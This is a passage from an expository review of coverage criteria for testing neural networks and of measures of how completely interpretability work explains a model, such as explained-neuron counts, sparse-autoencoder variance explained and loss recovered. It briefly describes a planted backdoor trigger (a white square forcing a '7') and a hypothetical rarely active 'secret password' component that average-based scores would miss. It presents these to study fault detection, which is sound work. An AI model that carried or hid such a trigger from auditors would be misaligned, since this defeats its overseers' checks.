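Most studies of neuron coverage use adversarial examples in place of faults. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gets it wrong. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard methods of producing them and added a term that rewards an even spread of activations within a layer, which tends to activate more neurons. They varied the strength of this term to get test suites with different coverage, and made 2,095 suites of 100 images each for eight networks. Six of the networks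 classified images and two steered a car.

Harel-Canada and colleagues correlated coverage with the share of altered images that the network got wrong, for each network, method and threshold. Eight networks, two methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only 2 were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both for the same network, and 33 were negative. They infer that raising neuron coverage is likely to harm defect detection.

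Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Many of the 33 negative correlations were close to zero, and only one was strong. The method also made coverage compete with attack success. As the researchers strengthened the coverage term, the average share of successful attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Adding any second goal to a search often makes it do worse at the first, so some of the negative correlation may come from how they built the suites. Still, a measure is not useful for judging a test suite if its correlation with errors changes sign from one network to the next.

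The same study found that coverage is easy to raise without better testing. The researchers took 30 images of each digit, all classified correctly by a network, and used a search algorithm to alter them to raise coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the network then classified 45% of the images as 8s. Images of an 8 tend to activate more neurons than images of other digits, so the algorithm could raise coverage by making the network more likely to classify any image as an 8. Fowler's warning that people can reach a coverage target with poor tests applies to search algorithms too.

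Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, checked whether coverage helps choose tests for retraining a network. They retrained some networks on generated tests that raised coverage and others on generated tests that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks. They judged quality by performance on adversarial examples, so their result depends on the same stand-in for faults.

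### Whether adversarial examples can stand in for faults

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adversarial examples are only a small part of what can go wrong. Developers also regard programming errors and badly chosen training settings as faults, and a network can make mistakes on unaltered inputs.

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) found adversarial examples almost everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, while natural inputs were sparse. A search designed to find adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not its coverage is high, and Li and colleagues suspect that this explains earlier successes of coverage-guided testing. If so, the number of successful attacks mostly measures the strength of the attack, which undermines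 the evidence for neuron coverage and also weakens Harel-Canada and colleagues' evidence against it.

Usman and colleagues partly answered the objection with a planted fault. They put a small white square in the corner of 600 training images, so that the network learned to classify any digit with the square as a 7. The network classified 98.6% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 10.4% of images with the square. They then replaced up to 10% of a set of 1,000 ordinary images with images that had the square. A measure sensitive to faults should have risen, but neuron coverage hardly changed at any threshold and fell slightly at 0.5. k-multisection and boundary coverage did rise, but that might only be because images with white squares are unusual.

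Kim and colleagues recommend testing coverage criteria on mutants, which are copies of a network with artificial versions of common developer mistakes. They made 101 mutants of an image classifier. The ordinary test images detected 44 of them. A second set, with small adversarial changes that left the original network's answers the same, detected 46. The difference is too small to rank the two sets, but a study that counted successful attacks would have given the second set a score of zero. Kim and colleagues note that nobody has yet assembled a comprehensive benchmark of real faults in networks.

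### Neural Coverage and three requirements for a criterion

In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which uses no thresholds. For one neuron, it is the variance of the activation over all tests, meaning the average squared distance from the mean. For a layer, it also includes the covariance of each pair of neurons, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The tester adds up the variances and the absolute values of the covariances, counting each pair twice, and divides by m², where m is the number of neurons in the layer. The sum over all layers is the Neural Coverage of the suite.

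Suppose a test suite for the spam network has one "prize" message and one "invoice" message. Each neuron is 1 on one message and 0 on the other, so both variances are 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25. Neural Coverage is (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.25. If the tester adds a "lunch" message, the variances fall to 0.22 and the covariance becomes −0.11. Neural Coverage drops to 0.17, even though the suite is better because it now tests all three words.

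Kim and colleagues argue that a measure with this property is not a coverage criterion. They set three requirements:

1. Coverage must never fall when somebody adds tests. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then coverage(X) ≤ coverage(Y).
2. Coverage must not depend on the order of the tests.
3. Coverage must have a known maximum, so that testers can tell how much is left and when to stop.

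They illustrate the first requirement with a neuron whose activations on two tests are +10 and −10, which gives a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, even though the added tests might be the most interesting in the suite.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed ignoring any test that would lower the score. But the score then depends on the order in which the tests are added. If the tests with ±10 come first, the tester ignores the other two and the score stays at 100. If the tests with ±5 come first, the score is 25, and it rises to 62.5 when the other two are added. To see whether order matters in practice, Kim and colleagues shuffled standard test sets 20 times for three image classifiers. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet,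 a larger collection. Differences of that size could easily reverse a comparison between two similar test suites.

Neural Coverage also has no maximum, so it cannot be expressed as a percentage. Because activations are much larger in some layers than in others, one layer can dominate the sum. In every case that Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total.

Ordinary neuron coverage meets all three requirements because it uses a threshold, so meeting them is far from enough to make a measure useful. Kim and colleagues think a criterion without thresholds might also meet them, perhaps by measuring the volume of activation space the tests reach, but such a criterion could be hard to compute.

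These requirements also make sense for completeness measures. Correctly explaining one more component should not lower the score, the order in which researchers explain components should not affect it, and they should be able to describe what a score of 100% would mean.

### Coverage criteria for language models

Nearly all of this work concerns image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on language models, including BERT, T5 and a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama. Testing whether coverage responds to errors is difficult mainly because any new input may raise coverage, even if the model handles it correctly. Ren and colleagues dealt with this by altering the same texts in two ways. For example, one model had to decide whether two questions about a medicine meant the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged,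 while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" made it wrong.

Adding the texts that caused mistakes raised coverage under most criteria, but adding the harmless ones raised it almost as much. For BERT-type models, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose by 2.6 percentage points with the texts that caused mistakes and by 2.4 with the harmless ones. Boundary coverage rose by 19.8 and 19.3 points, respectively. Averaged over all criteria and model types, the difference was only about 0.3 points. Some of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does respond to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to rely on it. This is also a reason to doubt the better performance of boundary coverage on images with white squares, since Usman and colleagues did not test harmless changes of a similar kind for comparison.

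The scores had other familiar problems. At a threshold of 0.25, ordinary texts already covered every neuron in BERT, so adding more texts could not raise the score. Neural Coverage fell whenever Ren and colleagues added texts that caused mistakes, as we would expect from the argument about variance.

Coverage did somewhat better as a measure of variety. It rose as expected with more varied texts in 26 of 33 combinations of criterion and model type, and with a more even mix of categories in 30 of 33. Using coverage of single neurons to guide a search for adversarial examples increased the number produced by less than 5%. These models are small by current standards, and the results might differ for larger ones.

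### Lines and neurons

On any given input, a line of code either runs or does not, and a fault in a line that does not run cannot affect the output. A neural network computes all its neurons on every input, and Usman and colleagues point out that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron. Only the neurons' values differ between inputs, and the tester decides which values count as active.

A neuron can also cause a failure by staying inactive. In the spam network with the missing connection from "invoice", an "invoice" message gets the wrong score because neuron 2 stays at zero when it should be 1. A test with this message reveals the fault in neuron 2 without covering it. This cannot happen with lines of code, and it makes coverage less useful even for finding gaps in the tests. If no test activated a neuron, the tests may still have checked that it stays inactive when it should, but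 they haven't checked what it does when active.

A programmer usually writes a line of code to do one thing, but a neuron can respond to several. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A photograph of a cat is enough to cover it, even if the test suite contains no cars. Neurons also work in combination. Ten neurons that can each be active or inactive have 1,024 possible combinations, and a single test that activates all ten gives them full coverage while trying only one of those combinations.

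Even when a neuron has one clear job, activating it does not reveal that job. A tester can reach 100% neuron coverage with an automatic search without looking at any individual neuron. The tool records that neuron 4,071 exceeded 0.75 on some test, but not which feature of the input raised its activation or how later layers used its output. To explain the neuron, someone would have to propose answers to both questions and check them on new inputs.

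## Counting explained neurons, features and parameters

The simplest completeness measure is the share of a network's neurons that somebody has explained. Networks have far too many neurons for people to explain by hand, so a team at OpenAI gave the job to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the three steps:

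1. GPT-2 XL reads 50,000 pieces of text. GPT-4 sees the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activation at each token (a word or part of a word), and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then sees only the explanation and a piece of text, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score about 0.

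Most explanations scored badly. About 1,700 neurons scored at least 0.8, so a count that uses this threshold gives GPT-2 XL a completeness of 0.6%. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that would be easier to explain. In one layer, these scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons. They chose the combinations for their high scores, which exaggerates the difference, but the result still suggests that single neurons are a poor unit to count.

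A better language model would probably write better explanations, but no short description fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The method also covers only what activates a neuron, not what it does next. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter or might help to count sentences, and the explanation would be the same.

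### Tests of the best-scoring explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neurons responded to only 64% of the sentences that should have activated them if the explanations were right, and the explanations fitted only 50% of the sentences that did activate them. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and it also responded to a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

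These explanations had scored well because the test was too easy. It used ten pieces of text for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the explanation will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

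Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's answers. They gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested had this effect.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of scoring explanations. They made correct explanations too broad by marking random extra inputs as matches, or too narrow by removing half of the matches. A usable score should fall in both cases, but only five of the 18 passed. Ordinary correlation passed, falling for over 99% of neurons when the explanation became too broad. Correlation on a mixture of top and random texts, as in the OpenAI study, fell for only 60%. EleutherAI,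 a research group, warns that this bias towards broad explanations gets worse for features that are rarely active.

### Scoring 70 million units without people

Published scores for image models are much higher, but they come from an easier task. In the standard experiment, a person sees some images that strongly activate a unit (a neuron, or a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of the image) and some that barely activate it. The person then sees two new images, one of each kind, and picks the one that strongly activates the unit, so random guessing would score 50%.

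Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced human participants with a model that judges how similar two images look. For each new image, the model compares its similarity to the strongly activating examples with its similarity to the weakly activating ones. A formula turns the results into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average over 20 such choices. These scores correlated with human scores at 0.80, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The researchers also used the scores to pick the units in two networks that should be easiest and hardest to interpret, and the results from 236 new participants matched the predictions.

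They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Each model's average score was between 0.80 and 0.91, and models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower averages.

The study measured how many units people could probably learn something about. This is useful for choosing a model to study, but it doesn't measure completeness, and an average of 0.91 doesn't mean that anyone has explained 91% of the units. Nobody wrote an explanation of any unit, and a unit whose strongest and weakest images look no different would still score about 0.5. The test also uses only extreme activations, so a unit can score well even if nobody could predict how it responds to ordinary images.

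### How many features there are

A network has a definite number of neurons, but researchers choose the number of features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before training it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. The larger ones contain some features that the smaller ones lack and others that closely resemble features in the smaller ones. The paper calls the choice of size subjective and recommends trying several.

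One reason for the resemblance is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Suppose a dictionary has ten features, and researchers have explained five of them, including "punctuation". If "punctuation" splits into three features that are just as easy to explain, the score rises from 5/10 to 7/12, or 58%, even though the network hasn't changed. If "punctuation" was instead unexplained, and its three replacements are too, the score falls to 5/12, or 42%.

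Splitting happens because training rewards describing each input with few features. Describing a comma as "punctuation" plus "comma" takes two features, while a single "comma" feature that includes what all punctuation has in common takes only one, so training favours the single feature if the dictionary has room for it. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the more general result that dictionary learning favours features that can switch off without restricting each other. "Punctuation" and "comma" don't meet this condition, because "comma" can never be active when "punctuation" is off.

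Sometimes the broad feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to cover, which researchers call absorption. A feature for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature already includes the information about the first letter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. A researcher who explained the first feature as "words starting with L" would be wrong about many such words.

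Larger dictionaries can also lower the score by splitting one role among several features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested which features clearly performed certain functions, and a smaller percentage passed in a model with 32,768 features than in one with 16,384. The paper suggests that the number of specialised features may stay about the same while the dictionary grows, and that some roles may be split among several features, each too weak to pass.

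### Different features from the same data

Even dictionaries of the same size differ when their training starts from different random numbers, which are set by a value called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and matched each feature in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close counterpart. For a much smaller model and dictionaries of about 33,000 features, the figure was 42%, and it fell as the dictionaries grew. Many of the features without a close counterpart were easy to explain, so any single dictionary probably leaves out features that researchers would want to know about.

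Training many dictionaries and pooling their features may never produce a complete list. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the smaller model, and about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this share as dictionaries were added levels off above zero. If that is right, every new dictionary will add new features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries on average. They used smaller dictionaries and a looser rule for what counts as a match, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions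 much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to things like punctuation and fragments of words.

Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they were not just noise. Similarly, any position on a flat map can be given as distances north and east, or as distances north-east and north-west. Both descriptions are correct but share no direction, and pooling the directions from many such descriptions would produce an endless list, even though the map has only two dimensions. This could explain why pooled dictionaries keep growing. It also suggests counting the dimensions of the region instead of its features, although nobody can explain a region of activation space in a phrase.

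A percentage of explained features therefore applies to only one dictionary. Stable features are safer to count, but an auditor would still need to know the dictionary's size, how many seeds the researchers tried, and what the dictionary leaves out.

### Explaining a single weight

The number of parameters is fixed, so the denominator is known, but what it means to explain a parameter is less clear. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study weights, the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs. They treat a weight as explained if a short rule correctly describes when it matters. To find such rules, they set the weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model propose rules for what those places have in common. One weight, for example, mattered mostly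 near words such as "called" and "shouted".

To test a rule, they keep the weight only where the rule holds and remove it elsewhere, then do the reverse. Suppose the loss is 2.00 for the intact model and 2.10 without the weight. (Real effects are far smaller.) If keeping the weight only where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.02, that recovers 80% of the effect. If keeping it only in the other places lowers the loss to 2.09, that recovers 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, so the rule passes the threshold of 0.75. A rule may hold in at most half of the text, since otherwise the rule "always" would pass for every weight.

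Two of the four models in the study are weight-sparse transformers, which their developers trained with nearly all weights forced to zero. The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Reliably, over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37% | 35% | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21% | 17% | 9.6% |
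| Ordinary model of simple stories | 13% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12% | 5% | 0.4% |

A study that used only the first column would have reported 12% for Pythia instead of 0.4%. The choice of denominator matters even more. About 99% of the code model's weights are zero, and these are arguably already explained because they do nothing. Counting them as explained would raise the model's score from 15% to just over 99%. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim exclude them from their rates.

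The code model comes from OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which looks for the smallest part of a network that can perform a given task. On average, these parts were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Their smaller size makes individual behaviours easier to study but doesn't show what share of the whole network anyone has explained.

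### Splitting the weights into components

Most networks aren't sparse, and hardly any of their individual weights have a simple explanation. Parameter decomposition looks for better items to count by writing the weights as a sum of components. The spam network from the first section has six weights leading into its neurons:

| | prize | invoice | lunch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
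| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

These are the sum of three components, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. Only the first component does anything when the message is "prize". There can be more components than neurons, so the method can handle superposition.

Researchers introduced two versions of parameter decomposition in 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition needs a full copy of the network's parameters for every component, which takes a lot of memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition uses smaller pieces that each belong to one weight matrix. It estimates which pieces are necessary for each input, then removes random combinations of the others to check that the output stays the same. Researchers mainly tested both methods on very small artificial networks.

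In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Their version also searches for the combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal does the most damage. They found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 were necessary at any one token. The decomposition leaves out the table that links tokens to activations, which holds more than half of the model's parameters, so explaining every piece would explain only about 42% of them.

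When the researchers varied the maximum number of pieces from half to four times its original value, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different definition of "in use"). Feature dictionaries for the same model used nearly all the entries they were given. The difference comes from requiring that any combination of unnecessary pieces can be removed. If the method split one piece into several near-duplicates and marked only one as necessary, the output would be wrong whenever the others stayed in.

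This is the most stable denominator so far, but the pieces still changed with the seed. The average similarity between a piece and its closest counterpart from another seed was 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct decomposition. The pieces also only approximate the model. Using only the necessary ones raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search found combinations of "unnecessary" pieces whose removal completely changed the output.

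Counting the explained pieces, which form the numerator, is a separate problem. A language model wrote a label of about eight words for practically every piece in use, so counting every labelled piece as explained would give nearly 100%. But one of the labels is "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". Bushnaq and colleagues examined only a few of the studied model's behaviours in detail and say their explanations of those are incomplete.

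### Copying an explained neuron

Counts of neurons and parameters have known denominators, but they have another weakness, which is that the score can change even when the network's output doesn't. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, A and B, and researchers have explained only A. The score is 50%. Now replace A with three identical copies, each with a third of A's outgoing weight. The copies have the same combined effect as A, so the network gives the same output for every input. But researchers have now explained three of the four neurons, so the score rises to 75%. With 99 copies it would be 99%. Replacing B with three copies instead would lower the score to 25%.

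A count of parameters changes in the same way, because each copy brings its own weights. A developer who had to meet a target could reach any score below 100% this way without explaining anything new. Something similar can happen unintentionally, because networks often contain several neurons with similar roles. Huang and colleagues note that neurons in the same layer of GPT-2 XL often have explanations with similar meanings.

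To be immune, a count has to give the same score to two networks that perform the same computation in different arrangements. Copying is one way to rearrange a network, and Paulo and Belrose mention two others. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output. Neither does multiplying everything that enters a neuron by 10 and dividing everything that leaves it by 10, if the neuron only replaces negative totals with zero. The second change makes the neuron's activations ten times larger, so a count that weights neurons by the size of their activations would not be immune. However, the score should be allowed to differ between networks that reach the same outputs by different steps, because they need different explanations.

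Counting features or components instead of neurons avoids the problem of simple copying. The three copies of A always have the same activation, so a good dictionary needs only one feature for all of them and one for B. Parameter decomposition can likewise treat the weights leading into the copies as one component. The score stays at 50%, although a dictionary with more features than it needs might still split A's feature.

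### Weighting items by their causal effect

Another possible solution is to weight each neuron by how much removing it changes the output. Suppose A, the explained neuron, adds 3 to the output on a typical input and B adds 1. The explained share is 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. After the copying, each of the three copies of A adds 1, so the share is still (1 + 1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75%.

This works only because the effects add up, and under most measures they don't. If we measure the increase in squared error, removing A increases the error by 3² = 9 and removing B increases it by 1, so the explained share is 9/10, or 90%. After the copying, removing any one neuron increases the error by 1, and the explained share falls to 3/4, or 75%.

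Backups cause a larger error. Suppose the next layer adds 1 to the output if it receives any signal from A. With three copies of A, removing any one has no effect because the other two still send a signal. Each copy therefore gets a weight of zero, and the explained share falls to 0% even though A's role is fully understood.

Effects can also cancel out, as those of "lunch" do in the spam network. Removing only the connection from "lunch" to neuron 1 changes the score of a "lunch" message from 0 to −1, and removing only the connection to neuron 2 changes it to +1, but removing both leaves it at 0. Bushnaq and colleagues would count both connections as necessary, because their method treats components as unnecessary only if removing them, separately or together, leaves the output unchanged.

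Removing all the explained neurons at once avoids the problems with copies and backups, because the number of neurons sharing a role doesn't matter. But it doesn't give a single answer. In the example with squared error, removing everything raises the error by (3 + 1)² = 16. Removing only the explained part raises it by 9, or 56% of the total. Removing only the unexplained part raises it by 1, so the explained part preserves 15/16 of the performance, or 94%. Copying neurons changes neither figure, and a researcher could report either as the share explained.

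Any such weight also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Bushnaq and colleagues count a piece as in use only if its average importance is above one in a million. A piece that is essential at one token in ten million, perhaps because it responds to a secret password, would fall below that limit and be left out of the denominator. Weighting pieces by average effect would keep it in the count but give it almost no weight. Either way, researchers could leave it unexplained and still report a score of almost 100%.

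## Variance explained and loss recovered

A researcher can measure how well an explanation substitutes for a network's real activations, which avoids having to list the network's parts. For a sparse autoencoder, this means measuring how close the reconstructed activations are to the originals (variance explained), or how well the network performs when the reconstructions replace the originals (loss recovered). Both figures are averages over a sample of text, so anything that rarely happens has little effect on them.

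### Errors in the activations

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual formula:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x is the list of a layer's activations at one token, x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of that list, and x̄ is the average of x over the sample. ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences over all neurons in the layer. Both averages run over all tokens in the sample. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one that always equals x̄ scores 0%.

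In the spam network from the first section, suppose the dictionary has no entry for "lunch" and the autoencoder may use only one entry per message. The autoencoder reproduces "prize" and "invoice" exactly, but it reconstructs "lunch" as (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), a squared error of 1. If the three words are equally common, the average error is 1/3 and the total variance is 4/9, so variance explained is 25%. Now suppose only 2 in 100 messages contain "lunch" and the rest are split evenly between "prize" and "invoice". The average error falls to 0.02 and the total variance is 0.50, so variance explained rises to 96%, even though the same dictionary still lacks one of the three features.

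Variance explained also depends on how large the activations are, not on how the network uses them. A feature with small activations adds little to the score even if later layers rely on it heavily.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Loss recovered measures the effect on the network's predictions instead. For a language model, the loss at one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in units called nats. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes three runs of the model over the same text. One uses the original activations, one uses the autoencoder's reconstruction of them at a chosen layer, and one sets that layer's activations to zero as a baseline. Researchers average the loss over all tokens in each run and then calculate

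loss recovered = (baseline loss − substituted loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that with this baseline, an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%. A reconstruction that raises the loss more than the baseline does has a negative score.

The baseline matters a great deal. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the substituted loss is 3.3. Setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 9.0, but setting it to its average activations raises it only to 4.5.

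| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered by the autoencoder | Loss recovered by always substituting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 9.0 | 95% | 75% |
| Mean ablation | 4.5 | 80% | 0% |

The autoencoder raises the network's loss by 0.3 nats in both rows. That increase is 5% of the gap between 3.0 and 9.0, but 20% of the gap between 3.0 and 4.5. The last column shows how much the zero baseline inflates scores. Replacing the activations at every token with their average would score 75%, even though it explains nothing about any input.

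Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI raised this objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They studied the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Setting the residual stream to zero causes such a high loss that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. Their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features for GPT-4, scored 98.2% against the zero baseline.

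Mean ablation isn't necessarily the right choice either, because the average may be a pattern of activations that the network never produces. Causal scrubbing uses a different baseline, the loss when the model's outputs are randomly paired with the correct answers. An auditor would do better to ask for the losses than the percentage, because the auditor can then calculate the score against any baseline.

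### Loss as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed comparing the substituted loss with the losses of weaker models. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 3.0, a similar model trained with half as much computation reaches 3.1, and one trained with a tenth as much reaches 3.3. An autoencoder that raises the first model's loss to 3.3 makes it only as good as the one trained with a tenth of the computation. Gao and colleagues found that their largest autoencoder, the one that scored 98.2%, made GPT-4 only as good as a model trained with a tenth of its computation.

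The two figures are far apart because a model makes most of its progress early in training, and the last small improvements take most of the computation. The 10% figure may therefore sound worse than it is, but it compares the damage with something developers care about.

Outside auditors would struggle to calculate this figure, because it requires a series of models trained in the same way. It also doesn't show which inputs are affected. A network running on reconstructed activations could be nearly perfect on most inputs and useless on a few, yet have the same average loss as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, which is probably a little worse at most things. The proposal has not replaced zero ablation, which *Beyond Redundancy* was still using in 2025.

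### What the reconstruction leaves out

How much worse a score of 85% is than 100% depends partly on whether the missing part is harmless noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used linear formulas to predict autoencoders' errors from the original activations of three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Depending on the autoencoder, the formulas accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself and 70% to 95% of the variation in its size from token to token. Engels and colleagues infer that autoencoders mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

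Larger dictionaries made their biggest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. In the middle layers, the part of the error that the linear formula could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, with the number of active features held fixed. A better method of choosing which features to use reduced the total error slightly but left this part almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that the unpredictable part doesn't consist of features that a bigger dictionary would learn. As evidence, they trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Those differences are small, but Gao and colleagues had also found that reconstruction error seems to level off above zero as dictionaries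 grow, so this kind of explanation may never account for 100% of the variance.

Both parts of the error raised the network's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless.

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. The most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. They trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. All four explained 71% of the variance, but one kind recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

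The frequencies explain much of this. The most common 7% of the features account for about half of all feature activations, and the rarer half account for less than 1%. Rare and common features have the same typical size when active, so an autoencoder could miss the rarer half and lose less than 1% of the variance. But rarity isn't the only problem. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally common, the same three kinds of autoencoder still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth kind recovered 99.9% of them.

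### Random networks and random dictionaries

An autoencoder gets the same scores for variance explained and loss recovered whether researchers have described all of its features or none. The scores are therefore at best upper limits on how much an explanation built from those features could account for. In the extreme case, as Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per input. It would store a copy of every possible pattern of activations.

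Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high scores require a network that has learned anything. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the parameters with random numbers. In many settings, autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the randomized networks about as well as they did for the trained networks. Automatically written explanations of the features also got similar scores, although the difference was larger for the smallest models. Reconstruction was often much worse when the researchers fed a trained network noise instead of words.

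Most words and topics are absent from any given passage, so text probably already has the kind of structure that autoencoders look for, and a random network may largely preserve that structure. Features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, but in the random networks they did not.

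These autoencoders arguably describe the random networks correctly, because the structure is present in the activations. But then high variance explained may mainly reflect how text passes through a network, not what the network has learned to do with it. Loss recovered partly avoids this problem. Heap and colleagues note that it makes sense only for a trained network, because a random one predicts badly whether or not its real activations are used, so it has no performance to recover.

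Korznikov and colleagues tried the reverse, putting random parts into the autoencoder while leaving the network alone. Here are their results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using dictionaries of 73,728 features with about 160 active at a time:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% |
| Feature directions kept close to random starting values | 79% |
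| Random rules for when each feature activates | 60% |
| Random feature directions | 58% |

The autoencoder still learned everything that the researchers had not fixed. In the second row, "close" means a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 (1 would be identical). Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could therefore be learned, so 79% is not the score of a random dictionary. Even so, an autoencoder with completely random directions explained more than half of the variance. Training clearly improves the score, but a score of 58% is not evidence that anybody has found the features the network uses.

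The dictionaries that stayed close to random values also did well on other tests. Their automatic explanations scored 0.88 on average across features, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries of the same kind. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new autoencoder show that it clearly beats such controls. An auditor could ask for the same comparison, which needs no more access than the original measurement required.

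### Whether higher scores mean more useful features

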